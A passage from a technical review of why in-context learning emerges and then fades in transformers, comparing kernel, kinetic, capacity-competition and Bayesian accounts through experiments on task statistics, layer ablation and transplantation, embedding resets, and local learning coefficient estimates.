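| Full memorizing predictor | 0.92 |

The order of the pieces therefore produces transience without a rival solution. The ridge-like part remains, but the learner adds terms that pull the estimate towards the training tasks. In the toy model of capacity competition, by contrast, ICL's list shrinks back to zero.

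In higher dimensions with random inputs, the match with ridge regression is only approximate. For eight-dimensional tasks, ignoring noise, the degree-three piece recovers about C/(C + 9) of the true task, where C is the context length. This is 64% for C = 16 and rises slowly as C grows. A degree-five piece that helps with new tasks adds about 21 percentage points, but the learner may also pick up memorizing pieces of the same degree. Turnbull and Simon haven't proved the decomposition in general, but its predicted eigenvalues and learning curves closely match their numerical results for several kernels.

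### Transience without circuits

Exact kernel machines can't process enough samples to reach the memorizing phase, so Turnbull and Simon used random-feature networks. These two-layer networks keep their random starting weights in the first layer and train only the output weights. They can't build new features, so they can't form an induction head or any other circuit.

They trained a network on K = 8 tasks in four dimensions, with five pairs in each context, and averaged the results of three trials. Error on new tasks dropped below that of the memorizing predictor after roughly 10⁵ to 10⁶ samples, as the network learned the degree-three piece, and was lowest once the network had fully learned it. From about 10⁷ samples, the network began to learn the next pieces, and the error rose back towards the memorizing predictor's level.

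This is a fairly strong argument against the idea that transience always requires two competing circuits. It doesn't rule out competition in transformers, which do have circuits. Turnbull and Simon also built the kernel for this task by hand. They left out the even degrees and made the output linear in the new input, which reduced the number of samples needed. The result shows that fixed features are enough for transience when the experimenter chooses suitable ones.

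In a second experiment, Turnbull and Simon used only four training tasks, each with three dimensions, and adjusted them to have zero mean and identity covariance. Four points that meet both conditions must be the corners of a regular tetrahedron, such as (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). With 96 pairs in each context, the network began to generalize after about 10⁶ samples and became nearly perfect on new tasks. It still hadn't memorized the four tasks after almost 10⁹ samples, though they ran the experiment only once.

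Four tasks can therefore be enough for generalization, even though they don't resemble draws from a normal distribution. The product of the three coordinates averages 1 over these corners, so the third cumulant isn't zero and memorizing terms exist from degree five onwards. The long context may explain why the network didn't learn these terms. In the theory, they shrink roughly as 1/C, where C is the context length, and their eigenvalues are also small. The degree-three part recovers about 96% of the task. Turnbull and Simon expect the network to memorize eventually.

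### Changing the shape of 256 tasks

Transformers can learn features, so the kernel theory might not apply to them. Turnbull and Simon tested it on 12-layer transformers with K = 256 regression tasks in eight dimensions and contexts of 16 pairs. They trained for 300,000 steps using Adam with a constant learning rate and no weight decay, so each task appeared about 75,000 times.

Every pool of tasks had exactly zero mean and identity covariance, but the pools differed in their higher cumulants. The ordinary pool was a normal sample adjusted to have this mean and covariance. For the other two, Turnbull and Simon used 128 vectors and their negatives, which removes all odd cumulants, and then adjusted the vectors numerically to reduce the fourth cumulant. The table gives the size of each cumulant as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

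| Pool of 256 tasks | Third cumulant | Fourth cumulant | When memorization begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 1.6 | 5.2 to 5.7 | First |
| Symmetric, fourth cumulant reduced | 0 | 2.39 | Later |
| Symmetric, fourth cumulant removed | 0 | At most 0.002 | Not during the run |

All three networks first approached ridge regression. The theory correctly predicted the order in which they left it.

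Turnbull and Simon label the middle pool 0.3, but this is relative to the pool's own starting value of 7.95. Its fourth cumulant is about 42% to 46% of the ordinary pool's. The ordinary pool also has a third cumulant, which a learner should exploit first according to the theory. Moving from the ordinary pool to the middle one therefore changes both the third and fourth cumulants. Only the comparison between the two symmetric pools comes close to isolating the fourth cumulant, and even there the numerical adjustment also lowered the sixth.

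### Whether the loss gap could explain the delay

Under the Bayesian formula, if changing the pool makes memorization less rewarding, the crossover should come later even if the kernel explanation is wrong. Turnbull and Simon plot the memorizing predictor's error on new tasks for each pool and argue that the differences are too slight to matter. However, the formula depends on the loss gap on the training tasks.

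That gap can hardly change either. Ridge regression's estimate is a linear function of the targets, so its average squared error depends only on the mean and covariance of the tasks. Those are identical in all three pools, so ridge regression's training loss is too. The memorizing predictor's loss can differ, but mostly in the first few positions of the context. Identifying one of 256 tasks takes 8 bits, and an early example provides about 2.5, because the signal has a variance of about 8 and the noise 0.25. After four or five examples, the memorizing predictor will usually have identified the task in any of the pools, and its error is then close to zero.

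Most of the gap is thus ridge regression's error at later positions, which the pools share. If the gap were 10% smaller without the fourth cumulant, the Bayesian crossover would come only 23% later, with p = 0.5 and the same complexity. Under the free-energy formula, the delay would be slightly more than 10%. Neither delay can explain a network that shows no memorization by the end of the run, unless the ordinary network also began to memorize only near the end.

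In the kernel theory, the loss gap equals the average squared difference between the two predictors, which is the combined size of all the pieces that separate them. If the gap stays nearly constant when the fourth cumulant is removed, memorization still lowers the loss by nearly as much, but the reduction shifts to pieces of higher degree, which have smaller eigenvalues and take longer to learn.

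### What each account has to accept

The kinetic account fits best. The reward for memorizing stays about the same, but the memorizing solution takes longer to learn, so the switch comes later. However, the theory derives the order of events for a kernel machine and doesn't predict how many steps a transformer will take. To test the timing, an experimenter could measure how quickly the memorizing solution forms for each pool when the network has no ridge-like solution to start from, and compare that with the observed delays.

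An explicit penalty on weight size can't be the cause, because the ordinary pool produced memorization without weight decay. Training could still implicitly favor small weights. For that to explain the results, the memorizing solution would need a smaller weight norm than the ridge regression solution in the ordinary pool, and the difference would have to be less in the symmetric pools. Nobody has measured those norms.

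Storage doesn't explain the delay, since all three networks have 256 tasks to store. The symmetric pools should even be easier to store, because a network that represents the rule "each vector and its negative" needs only 128 vectors, or 1,024 numbers, while the ordinary pool requires 2,048. A capacity explanation based on shared circuits could still fit the delay if the memorizing circuit forms more slowly, but then the cause would be learning speed rather than capacity.

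Whether the Bayesian account predicts the observed order depends on how it measures complexity. Program length doesn't predict it, because the two symmetric pools need programs of the same length, and both programs should be shorter than the ordinary pool's once they use the symmetry. A measure of how difficult a function is for the network could predict it. In a kernel machine, for example, moving the reward to higher degrees raises the norm of the memorizing solution. With such a measure, the Bayesian account predicts the delay, and its prediction is nearly the same as the kinetic account's.

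Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalization depends on how close the tasks are to a normal distribution, not on how many there are. Their transformer experiment held the number of tasks, K, at 256, so it supports the claim about the distribution better than the claim about the number. Varying K while holding the statistics fixed would test the second claim. The cumulants of a random sample shrink roughly as 1/√K, so an ordinary pool of 1,024 tasks should have a fourth cumulant of about 2.7, close to the middle pool's 2.39. An experimenter could make the larger pool symmetric too and adjust its fourth and sixth cumulants to match the middle pool's exactly. If only the statistics matter, networks trained on 256 and on 1,024 tasks should start to memorize at about the same time. If storage or the number of repetitions also matters, networks trained on the larger pool should take longer.

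## Freezing, ablating and transplanting parts of the network

Changing the data or the weight decay affects the whole network, so researchers can't use it to find which weights make in-context learning (ICL) fade. They can instead intervene on one part, such as a layer or an attention head, and test each solution afterwards. The results matter most for the capacity-competition account, in which the two solutions need the same parts. In Nguyen and Reddy's kinetic model, by contrast, the solutions compete without sharing weights.

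Ablation means removing a part from a trained network, for example by setting its output to zero, and measuring how much accuracy drops. It shows what the network uses at that moment, but it can miss parts that have a backup. If two heads both copy the right label, removing just one changes little. Ablation also can't show why the network came to use a part.

Freezing keeps some weights fixed while the rest continue to train. If in-context learning normally fades but lasts when one layer is frozen, then the fading requires changes in that layer. A related method, clamping, holds a quantity such as an attention pattern at a value the researcher chooses.

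Transplanting copies weights from one network, or from one point in training, into another. If weights from a memorizing network help a new network learn ICL, those weights can support both memorization and ICL.

### What the network uses after the switch

Singh and colleagues ablated parts of their two-layer Omniglot network at the end of training, when context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) had replaced ICL. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and copies the value vectors of the positions that match. In the second layer, all three kinds of vector can depend on the first layer's output. Singh and colleagues removed this dependence for one kind of vector at a time.

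| What they removed | Accuracy on the CIWL test (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% |
| The first layer's direct effect on the output | 98.5% |
| The first layer's effect on second-layer query vectors | 95.4% |
| The first layer's effect on second-layer value vectors | 59.3% |
| The first layer's effect on second-layer key vectors | 57.5% |
| The direct path from the input embedding to the output | 96.7% |
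| All attention heads | 62.5% |

The first layer has little direct effect on the output, but the second layer depends on it heavily for its keys and values. The last row measures pure in-weights learning (IWL), because the network has no access to the context without attention heads. Without them, it scores the correct label above another label 62.5% of the time. The network has therefore learned a little through pure IWL, but it needs the heads for most of its accuracy.

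Singh and colleagues also tested second-layer heads one at a time, switching off the others and clamping the remaining head's attention so that it was split between the correct and the incorrect label in the context. The more attention the correct label received, the more often the network output it. So each of these heads copies a label from the context, and CIWL consists of attending to the correct label and copying it.

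A network with only one attention layer learned CIWL just as well, so CIWL does not require the strong dependence between layers seen in the two-layer network. That dependence is necessary for an induction head, which suggests that CIWL in the two-layer network uses machinery that also supports ICL.

The heads are hard to separate from one another. Singh and colleagues found that sharpening one head's attention raised accuracy when that head worked alone, but often lowered it when all the heads were active. They tentatively suggest that the heads jointly store the 12,800 links between characters and labels, because the layer has only eight heads with eight dimensions each. If so, a researcher can't remove the memorized labels by removing one head.

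### Swapping layers between checkpoints

Singh and colleagues combined layers from different checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during a run) to find out which part of the network changed when CIWL replaced ICL, which ablating the final network doesn't show.

In one experiment, the input embedding and first layer from a chosen checkpoint replaced those in all later checkpoints. The combined networks kept behaving like the chosen checkpoint. A network with a first layer from the period when in-context learning was dominant still used in-context learning, even if its second layer came from much later.

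In the other experiment, they put the final second layer and unembedding into every checkpoint. Apart from the flat stretch at the start of training, this changed little. ICL still rose and fell on nearly the original schedule, even though the second layer came from a network that used CIWL. The switch from ICL to CIWL therefore happens in the first layer, while the second layer works in nearly the same way before and after it.

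The attention patterns suggest how this works. Under ICL, the two layers form an induction head. At each label's position, first-layer heads attend to the previous token, which is the image paired with that label, and the second layer compares that image with the query. Under CIWL, the first-layer heads at the label's position attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe, but couldn't directly verify, that these heads convert the label into something like a typical image of its character. The second layer could then compare the query with this learned image instead of one from the context.

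This is good evidence for shared parts, but it isn't a freezing experiment, because Singh and colleagues swapped weights into saved checkpoints and didn't continue training. If they had frozen the first layer at the ICL peak and trained the second, the second layer might have learned CIWL on its own, as the single-layer network did. The swaps show where the change happened in an ordinary run, but not whether training would have produced it another way if some weights had been frozen.

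These experiments also don't show that the first layer is too small for both strategies. It has eight heads, and in principle some could attend to the previous token while others attend to the label. The toy model of capacity competition assumes that the two uses exclude each other. The experiments show one replacing the other, as the assumption predicts, but an asymptotic preference for CIWL could also lead the network to reassign heads it no longer needs.

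### Second-layer weights that serve both solutions

If the second layer serves both strategies, weights learned for CIWL should help a network learn ICL. Singh and colleagues tested this on ICL-only data, in which labels change between sequences but stay consistent within each one, so memorizing them is useless.

A network trained from scratch on ICL-only data surprisingly stayed on a loss plateau for a long time, even though ICL appeared quite quickly on the ordinary data, where there was a competing solution. Singh and colleagues then took the second layer and unembedding from the end of the ordinary run, froze them in a new network and trained the rest on ICL-only data. This network learned ICL rapidly. The transplant probably supplied some of the parts that an induction head needs before it starts to help.

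However, the ordinary run had used ICL before it used CIWL, so its second layer might have kept something from the ICL period. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues trained a network on CIWL-only data, with sequences like those in the CIWL test. They transplanted the second layer and unembedding from several points in that run and again trained on ICL-only data.

The transplant helped only if the weights came from between about 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into training, or roughly steps 306,000 to 984,000. Weights from earlier or later in the run didn't lead to ICL. The failures with earlier weights show that freezing just any second layer isn't enough. Singh and colleagues think the later weights had become too specialized in CIWL.

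The late weights from the CIWL-only run failed, but the final weights from the ordinary run worked, even though both networks relied on CIWL. Either the ordinary data kept the second layer suitable for ICL, or the earlier ICL left a lasting effect. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by transplanting the second layer from a network trained on ordinary data with ICL blocked throughout.

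Singh and colleagues also took checkpoints from the CIWL-only run and continued training the whole network on ordinary data. ICL appeared and then faded in runs started from early checkpoints, but never appeared in runs started from later ones, where CIWL was complete. They conclude that ICL can emerge only while CIWL is incomplete.

This last result can be explained without shared parts. In the kinetic account, a finished memorizing solution leaves almost no error to drive the learning of ICL, even if the two have no weights in common. A Bayesian learner that had already moved to the more accurate solution would also be expected to stay there. The transplants are stronger evidence for sharing, because the kinetic model doesn't explain why weights trained only for CIWL should speed up the learning of ICL.

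### Two explanations that the experiments rejected

Singh and colleagues considered two other explanations for why ICL emerges and then fades, and rejected both.

One possibility is that the network needs ICL as a step on the way to CIWL. The CIWL-only run had already shown that CIWL can form without ICL, but ordinary data might still require ICL first. Singh and colleagues therefore trained a network on ordinary data and prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, which disables ICL. CIWL formed much as before, so it doesn't need ICL. The help goes mainly from CIWL to ICL, through CIWL's second-layer weights.

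The clamp also tests an effect that both the kinetic and capacity models predict. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, ICL slows memorization by removing most of the loss, so a network without ICL should memorize sooner. In the toy model of capacity competition, the loss includes the product (L_ICL + μ)·L_CIWL. With μ = 0.1, the first factor is 0.1 when ICL is complete and 1.1 when ICL is blocked, so blocking ICL makes the gradient that reduces CIWL's loss 11 times as large. CIWL should form much faster, unless the shared lists take longer to form without ICL.

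In the transformer, the clamp had little effect on the timing. The optimizer may explain this, since Adam's steps depend little on the size of the gradients. Repeating the clamp with plain gradient descent would test that explanation. If CIWL still formed on the same schedule, that would cast doubt on whether the slowdown occurs in this network, and on which part of each model produces it.

The other rejected explanation is that the starting weights happen to be close to an ICL solution. This resembles the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a randomly initialized network contains small subnetworks that can train well on their own. If ICL came from such a subnetwork, removing it at the start should prevent ICL.

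Singh and colleagues identified first-layer heads 1, 4 and 7 as supplying the previous-token information. In checkpoints from around the ICL peak (about 3 million to 15 million sequences), ablating these heads reduced accuracy on the ICL test to chance. When they retrained the network from the same initial weights with the three heads ablated throughout, ICL still appeared, though slightly later, and it faded a little more slowly. Other heads had evidently supplied the previous-token information instead.

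The slower fading is hard to interpret. If the strategies compete for first-layer heads, having five heads instead of eight should have strengthened the competition and sped up the fading. But CIWL also lost three heads, which could have slowed its growth. The reported comparison covers one starting point, so the difference in timing could also be chance.

The starting weights can still determine which circuit a network uses for ICL. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studied a simplified attention network in which several ICL circuits could solve the same task. Sharp boundaries separated the starting weights that led to one circuit from those that led to another. This fits the head-removal experiment, in which ICL emerged through a different set of heads.

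ICL did depend on how the network encoded position, a seemingly minor part of the architecture. In two-layer networks without MLP layers, Singh and colleagues saw ICL emerge only when the network learned a separate vector for each position. It didn't appear with fixed sinusoidal or rotary encoding. They suspect that previous-token heads are hard to learn with those encodings. The shared second layer helps ICL emerge, but the first layer must also be able to learn its part quickly enough.

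*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) applied similar reasoning to the experiment that blocked ICL, but in language models and by changing the training signal instead of the network's parts. It left out the loss on tokens that an induction circuit could predict, which removed much of the incentive to copy. Copying fell substantially, but the models still learned to solve in-context tasks whose answers don't appear in the input. As with CIWL, this later ability didn't depend on the copying circuit that usually forms around the same time.

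### Evidence for independent subcircuits

Contrary to what Singh and colleagues found, Nguyen and Reddy assume in their minimal model that the head and the MLP share no weights. The model predicts how the loss on ICL sequences relates to the loss on IWL sequences, and checking that prediction tests the assumption indirectly.

After ICL has faded, the MLP gives every memorized item a large score φ for its correct label, so the loss on IWL sequences is about exp(−φ). The items in ICL sequences are new, so the MLP's score has about the same size but a random sign. The sign is wrong half the time, and the loss is then about φ, so the average loss is φ/2. For φ = 5, the IWL loss is about 0.007 and the ICL loss is 2.5. This mirrors the relation that holds while ICL is dominant, and the one-layer transformers followed both closely.

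Singh and colleagues' network couldn't follow the relation after the switch. CIWL works only when the correct label is in the context, and IWL sequences don't contain that label, so the IWL loss stays high even when CIWL is complete. Testing for the relation can therefore distinguish independent memorization from this kind of sharing.

But Nguyen and Reddy derived their formulas only for the periods when one part dominates. If the two parts are independent, the losses in the middle of the switch can also be predicted. Suppose that φ and the head's strength w are both 2.9. On either kind of test sequence, the two scores agree half the time, with a loss of about 0.003, and cancel half the time, with a loss of about 0.69. The average loss should therefore be about 0.35 on both kinds. If the measured losses differed from this, the two parts would be interfering with each other, which would be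 hard to detect when one part is close to zero.

The one-layer transformer doesn't physically separate the two parts either. Its MLP receives the sum of the query and the head's output, so the ICL signal passes through the same MLP that memorizes labels. Nguyen and Reddy stress that they didn't derive the minimal model from the transformer, but proposed it because it reproduces the transformer's behaviour. The close match in the losses shows that the transformer acts as if the parts were separate, but it isn't direct evidence about the weights. A more direct test would be to ablate the head and then the MLP's response to the query, and measure each kind of loss.

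### Why the architecture may decide what is shared

In Nguyen and Reddy's task, each token contains both an item and its label, so a single attention layer is enough for ICL. The head can match the query with an item and read the label from the same position. In the Omniglot task, the image and its label are separate tokens, so one layer has to combine them before a second layer can match and copy. CIWL reuses the second layer of this two-layer circuit.

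The two networks also store what they memorize in different places. Nguyen and Reddy's MLP has to store only one of two labels for each item, so it can memorize without help from the context. The attention-only Omniglot network can choose between the two labels in the context far more easily than among all 12,800, and the heads that copy labels for ICL already let it do this. Both results may therefore be correct for their own networks.

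Gibson and colleagues studied an intermediate case, a Markov-chain transformer with both attention and MLP layers. They traced its circuits by ablating edges, which are connections from one part of the network to a later part, such as from the first attention layer to the second MLP. For each edge, they replaced the vector it carries with the average over a batch of sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. Networks restricted to the traced circuits, with minor alterations, kept much of their performance, so the circuits are close to sufficient as well as necessary.

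The first attention layer attends to the previous symbol both when the network counts transitions and when it uses memorized ones, but the second layer's behavior changes. When the network counts transitions, the second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads what followed them. When the network uses memorized transitions, the second layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence to identify the chain. Singh and colleagues found the reverse, with the second layer shared and the first changing.

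| Network | What stays the same during the switch | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Two attention layers, no MLP (Singh and colleagues) | Second layer matches and copies | First-layer heads move from the previous token to the label itself |
| One attention layer with an MLP (Nguyen and Reddy) | Nothing shared, by assumption | Head weakens while the MLP memorizes |
| Two attention layers with MLPs (Gibson and colleagues) | First layer attends to the previous symbol | Second layer moves from matching to broad pooling |

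Solutions that share parts of a network also don't have to interfere with each other. Musat and colleagues show mathematically that, for a broad class of tasks, gradient descent can keep an attention network's weights within a small set of interpretable directions if the weights start there. One direction matches a token with an identical token in the context, as ICL requires. Another matches a token with a partner that the network memorized during training. A single head can contain both directions, so two solutions may use different directions in the same head, and a researcher can measure each direction separately. The solutions still compete for the head's attention, because the attention over all positions must add up to 1.

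These results weaken any version of the capacity account in which solutions always compete for the same part of the network. The part they compete for depends on the architecture and the task, so researchers have to identify it before they can use the account to predict, for example, the effect of adding heads to the first layer.

### Resetting the embeddings

Some networks store part of what they memorize in the embedding, the table that gives each token its initial vector. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) repeatedly erased this table during training to stop the network from relying on it.

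They distinguish two kinds of ICL. Conditional ICL is the usual kind, tested on tokens the network has seen. Structural ICL also works when a token's vector is random, so the network can't have stored anything about it. A person uses something like structural ICL to work out that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug".

In their main task, a small six-layer transformer classifies a word as a noun or an adjective. The network receives a short phrase such as "dog is happy" and a query word, and must output a pattern of the two words that depends on the query's class. It can infer the class from the phrase or memorize it in the word's embedding. The vocabulary has 10,000 words, and 10% of them can be either class, which mildly encourages the network to use the context.

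With ordinary training, accuracy on random tokens peaked early and then collapsed, regardless of how the words were distributed. Conditional ICL often remained, so the network could still use information from the phrase to override a memorized class, but only for words whose embeddings it had trained. Raising weight decay λ from 0.01 to 0.1 made little or no difference, although moderate weight decay had preserved ICL in the 12-layer Omniglot network.

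Anand and colleagues then used active forgetting, which resets the whole embedding table to random values every 1,000 steps. The table is also the network's output layer, so each reset erased both. Structural ICL became nearly perfect and lasted, and the network no longer favoured IWL for any group of words. But the network couldn't keep any information in the embeddings, which is a disadvantage when the context doesn't contain the answer.

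A second method, temporary forgetting, applies the resets only at the beginning of training and then lets the embeddings train normally. The resulting network memorized common words but used the context for rare and unseen ones. If the resets stopped too early, structural ICL persisted only sometimes.

The results also held in a four-layer network on a version of the item-label task that used 1,600 learned tokens instead of images. Active forgetting again preserved structural ICL and removed IWL. Temporary forgetting, with a reset every 1,000 steps for the first 8,000 steps, preserved structural ICL while the network memorized common tokens.

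Anand and colleagues also tried a milder version on GPT-2 large, OpenAI's 2019 language model. In each of 2,000 fine-tuning steps, they replaced the embeddings of about 10% of the tokens with random vectors, and afterwards restored the original embeddings. They tested the model on syllogisms of the form "All X are Y, all Y are Z, therefore all X are ...", in which an unseen token could stand for X. Accuracy rose from 0.02 to 0.927 with unseen tokens and fell only from 0.933 to 0.923 with familiar ones.

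These experiments show that two strategies can coexist in one network, which counts against the strongest form of capacity competition. But the coexistence may depend on how often each word appears. After temporary forgetting, the embeddings of common words separated into nouns and adjectives, while those of rare words still resembled random vectors. The kinetic account would explain this difference well, because rare words receive few updates after the resets stop. With much longer training, the network might memorize the rare words too.

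The loss of structural ICL may also differ from the fading in the Omniglot experiments. After ordinary training, the learned embeddings were far from the random ones, and structural ICL disappeared at about the time the embeddings began to encode word class. The ICL circuit might still have existed but been unable to process vectors unlike those it had recently been trained on. Conditional ICL survived, which supports this explanation. If it is correct, resetting the embeddings worked partly because it made random vectors a normal part of the training data, not only because it erased memories.

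A control could separate these two effects by keeping the memorized embedding table intact and replacing a small share of the tokens with random vectors, as in the GPT-2 experiment, but throughout training. If structural ICL lasted as well as it does when the embeddings are reset, familiarity with random vectors would be enough to explain its persistence.

### The freezing experiments that remain

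None of these studies reports freezing the memorizing part of a network at the ICL peak and continuing to train the rest with weight decay at zero. Singh and colleagues swapped layers between checkpoints or froze transplanted layers from the start of a new run. Nguyen and Reddy never froze the MLP in their transformer. Anand and colleagues erased memorized information, but they reset only the embedding and trained with weight decay.

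The experiment needs a network in which ICL fades at λ = 0, which rules out the one-layer transformer. The attention-only Omniglot network is also a poor choice, because its first layer carries both strategies and its second layer could learn CIWL by itself. The 12-layer Omniglot network is better because ICL faded there without weight decay, and the selective penalties suggested that its MLP layers and image encoder hold much of the memorized information. A researcher could freeze those parts at the ICL peak and keep training the attention layers.

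The accounts then make different predictions about the strength of ICL. In Nguyen and Reddy's model with λ = 0, the head's strength w keeps growing, though slowly, because the frozen MLP leaves some loss to remove. In the toy model of capacity competition, ICL settles at a level that depends on how much CIWL had formed at the time of the freeze. With the shared lists complete, and u and v as the fractions of ICL and CIWL that have formed, the loss is lowest at

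u = (1 − v)² / ((1 − v)² + αv²)

For α = 0.1 this gives:

| Share of CIWL formed at the freeze, v | Share of ICL that remains, u |
|---|---|
| 25% | 99% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 75% | 53% |
| 90% | 11% |

Both models predict that ICL will last if the researcher freezes the memorizing part near the ICL peak. A free-energy argument leads to the same prediction, because the network can no longer reach the more complex solution. If ICL faded anyway, none of these three explanations would be sufficient. The attention layers might have learned to memorize on their own, which the CIWL and IWL tests would reveal. If they hadn't, the most likely cause would be a hidden pressure on the ICL weights.

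The reverse experiment, freezing the ICL heads and training everything else, better separates the capacity and kinetic accounts, because they make different predictions about whether memorization then stalls partway or slowly finishes. Both experiments need a control run with the same number of randomly chosen weights frozen, since freezing any large part of a network may slow its learning.

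## Measuring complexity with the local learning coefficient

In the Bayesian account, a network keeps the generalizing solution until the memorizing solution's better fit to the data outweighs its extra complexity. An experiment can test this only if it measures complexity independently of when the network switches. If researchers infer complexity from how late the network adopts a solution, the account will fit any delay. Carroll and colleagues therefore estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) of their trained networks, while Wurgaft and colleagues compress a program for each predictor and use the compressed size.

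### What the LLC counts

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC by looking at the weights around a solution. Some of those weights keep the loss within a small tolerance δ of its minimum. As δ shrinks, the volume V of that region shrinks too, and the LLC, Λ, is the rate at which this happens:

V(δ) ∝ δ^Λ

Some minima also have a slowly varying logarithmic factor, which doesn't change Λ.

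Suppose a network has a single weight w and a minimum at w = 0. If the loss is w², the weights with loss at most δ lie between −√δ and √δ. This interval has length 2√δ, so Λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2δ^(1/4), so Λ = 1/4.

| Tolerance δ | Length of the region for loss w² | Length of the region for loss w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The w⁴ solution is simpler because its weight needs less precision. For small errors, Λ is roughly the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve the error. When weights act independently, their contributions to Λ add up, so a network with 1,000 weights that each affect the loss quadratically has Λ = 500. A weight with no effect on the loss contributes nothing.

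The LLC does not depend on how steep a minimum is. It is 1/2 for both w² and 100w², though the second loss is much steeper. It also stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables, unlike the weight norm. In theory, researchers can therefore use the LLC to distinguish the Bayesian explanation from one based on norm pressure.

### How researchers estimate it

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near the trained weights w* and record how much the loss rises:

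estimated Λ = B × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

The sampler draws weights w with probability proportional to

exp( −B·L(w) − g·‖w − w*‖²/2 )

B acts as a sample size, and g sets how strongly the samples are held near w*. In the one-weight example with loss w² and g = 0, the samples follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2B). Their average loss is 1/(2B), and multiplying by B gives 1/2. For w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4B), so multiplying by B gives 1/4.

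The sampling procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at w* and takes small gradient steps with added random noise. With step size s, each step is

w ← w − (s/2)·( B·∇L(w) + g·(w − w*) ) + noise of variance s

Each step needs only a small batch of data, so it takes about as much compute as a training step. Lau and colleagues checked the estimator against known theoretical values in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters.

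*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the procedure fails when its settings are wrong. The table combines the paper's advice with the values that Carroll and colleagues used.

| Setting | Value in Carroll and colleagues | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size B | 30 | Too large: the sampler needs tiny steps and very long chains |
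| Tether strength g | 0.01 | Too weak: the chain escapes to a better solution |
| Step size s | 0.00005 | Too large: the estimate explodes; too small: it doesn't converge |
| Chain length | 4,000 steps, the first 2,500 discarded | Too short: the chain doesn't explore the region |

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) likewise reports that its estimates needed tuning to be numerically stable.

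In theory, B should be n/log n, which is about 8 million for the 153.6 million training samples in Carroll and colleagues' runs, but they used B = 30. By the estimator's formula, the sampled networks' average loss then exceeds the trained network's by Λ/30. If the estimate Λ were 30, for example, the loss would rise by 1, which is eight times the noise variance of 0.125 in their task. The estimate therefore describes a fairly wide neighbourhood of the trained network, rather than the vanishingly small one in the definition.

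The chains are also too short to explore directions in which the loss rises slowly. With the settings in the table, and ignoring batch noise, a weight with loss w² correctly contributes 0.50 to the estimate, but a weight with loss 0.01w² contributes about 0.05 instead of 0.50. This matters for comparisons with norm pressure. If later layers grow until the output responds ten times as strongly to a weight, the loss along that weight goes from 0.01w² to w², and its contribution to the estimate rises tenfold with no change in the true LLC. If a normalization step follows the weight instead, larger weights make the loss less steep, so the estimate can fall.

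The LLC is defined at a minimum, but a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimates were stable throughout training if the tether was strong enough, but they have no theory that explains why. The problem is probably worst during a switch, when a better solution lies nearby. A sampler that drifts towards that solution reaches lower losses, which lowers the estimate just when the Bayesian account predicts a rise.

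### Trained networks with different numbers of tasks

The Bayesian account predicts that complexity is low while the network generalizes, then rises as memorization takes over and the loss falls. For regression, it also requires the memorizing solution to have a higher local learning coefficient (LLC) than ridge regression at the values of K, the number of tasks, where transience occurs.

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights, four attention heads per layer and a width of 512. They varied the number of training tasks, K, from 1 to 32,768, and also trained on unlimited tasks. Each run used Adam without weight decay for 150,000 steps. All the networks started from the same weights, and each larger set of tasks contained the smaller ones, so the runs differed only in their tasks. The main results come from one seed, though three smaller architectures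 behaved similarly.

The LLC depends on the architecture, so nobody can calculate it for an ideal predictor. For ridge regression, Carroll and colleagues instead used the final LLC of the network trained on unlimited tasks. For memorization, they used the final LLCs of networks with K up to 128, whose predictions had come close to those of the memorizing predictor. These LLCs rose with K and passed the ridge value at about the K where transience began. At large K, the networks' LLCs converged on the ridge value.

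This agrees with the predicted order, but the comparison is indirect. Lau and colleagues note that the LLC depends on the data distribution, and the ridge value comes from a network trained on different data. Comparing the two solutions directly at K = 64 would require the LLC of a ridge-like network on the 64-task data. But ridge regression isn't a minimum on that data, because memorizing would lower the loss.

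Some chains may not have converged either. Carroll and colleagues compared the beginning and end of each chain at 25 checkpoints. The difference was below 1% at 16 of them and below 2% at 22. Among the least converged were the chains for the final checkpoints of runs with few tasks, which are used to estimate the LLC of memorization. Most of the chains also failed a standard convergence test, the Geweke diagnostic, but Carroll and colleagues disregarded this because the test reacts to very small trends. A chain that is still spreading out from w* gives too low an estimate, so part of the low complexity measured at small K could be an artefact.

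Above K = 32, the memorizing networks' LLC unexpectedly stopped rising. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may not fully approximate the memorizing predictor. They also couldn't measure memorization for K of 362 or more, because no network memorized at those values.

The plateau makes the delay harder to explain. The table shows when the loss on new tasks was lowest, which marks the peak of the ridge-like phase. The learning rate rose steadily until step 50,000, so it was still increasing at each peak.

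| Number of tasks, K | Step of lowest loss on new tasks | Learning rate, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | 5% |
| 32 | 3,180 | 6% |
| 64 | 9,200 | 18% |
| 128 | 14,700 | 29% |
| 256 | 29,700 | 59% |

The peak came 4.6 times later at K = 128 than at K = 32. If the complexity gap stayed constant and the peak moves in step with the crossover, the free-energy formula implies that the loss gap fell to about a quarter of its K = 32 value. Such a large drop seems unlikely, because identifying one of 128 tasks takes 7 bits, compared with 5 bits for one of 32, and each early example supplies about 3 bits. The memorizing predictor therefore needs less than one extra example to identify the task. Either the LLC estimates are too low above K = 32, or something other than the LLC and the loss gap sets the timing.

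### LLC curves during training

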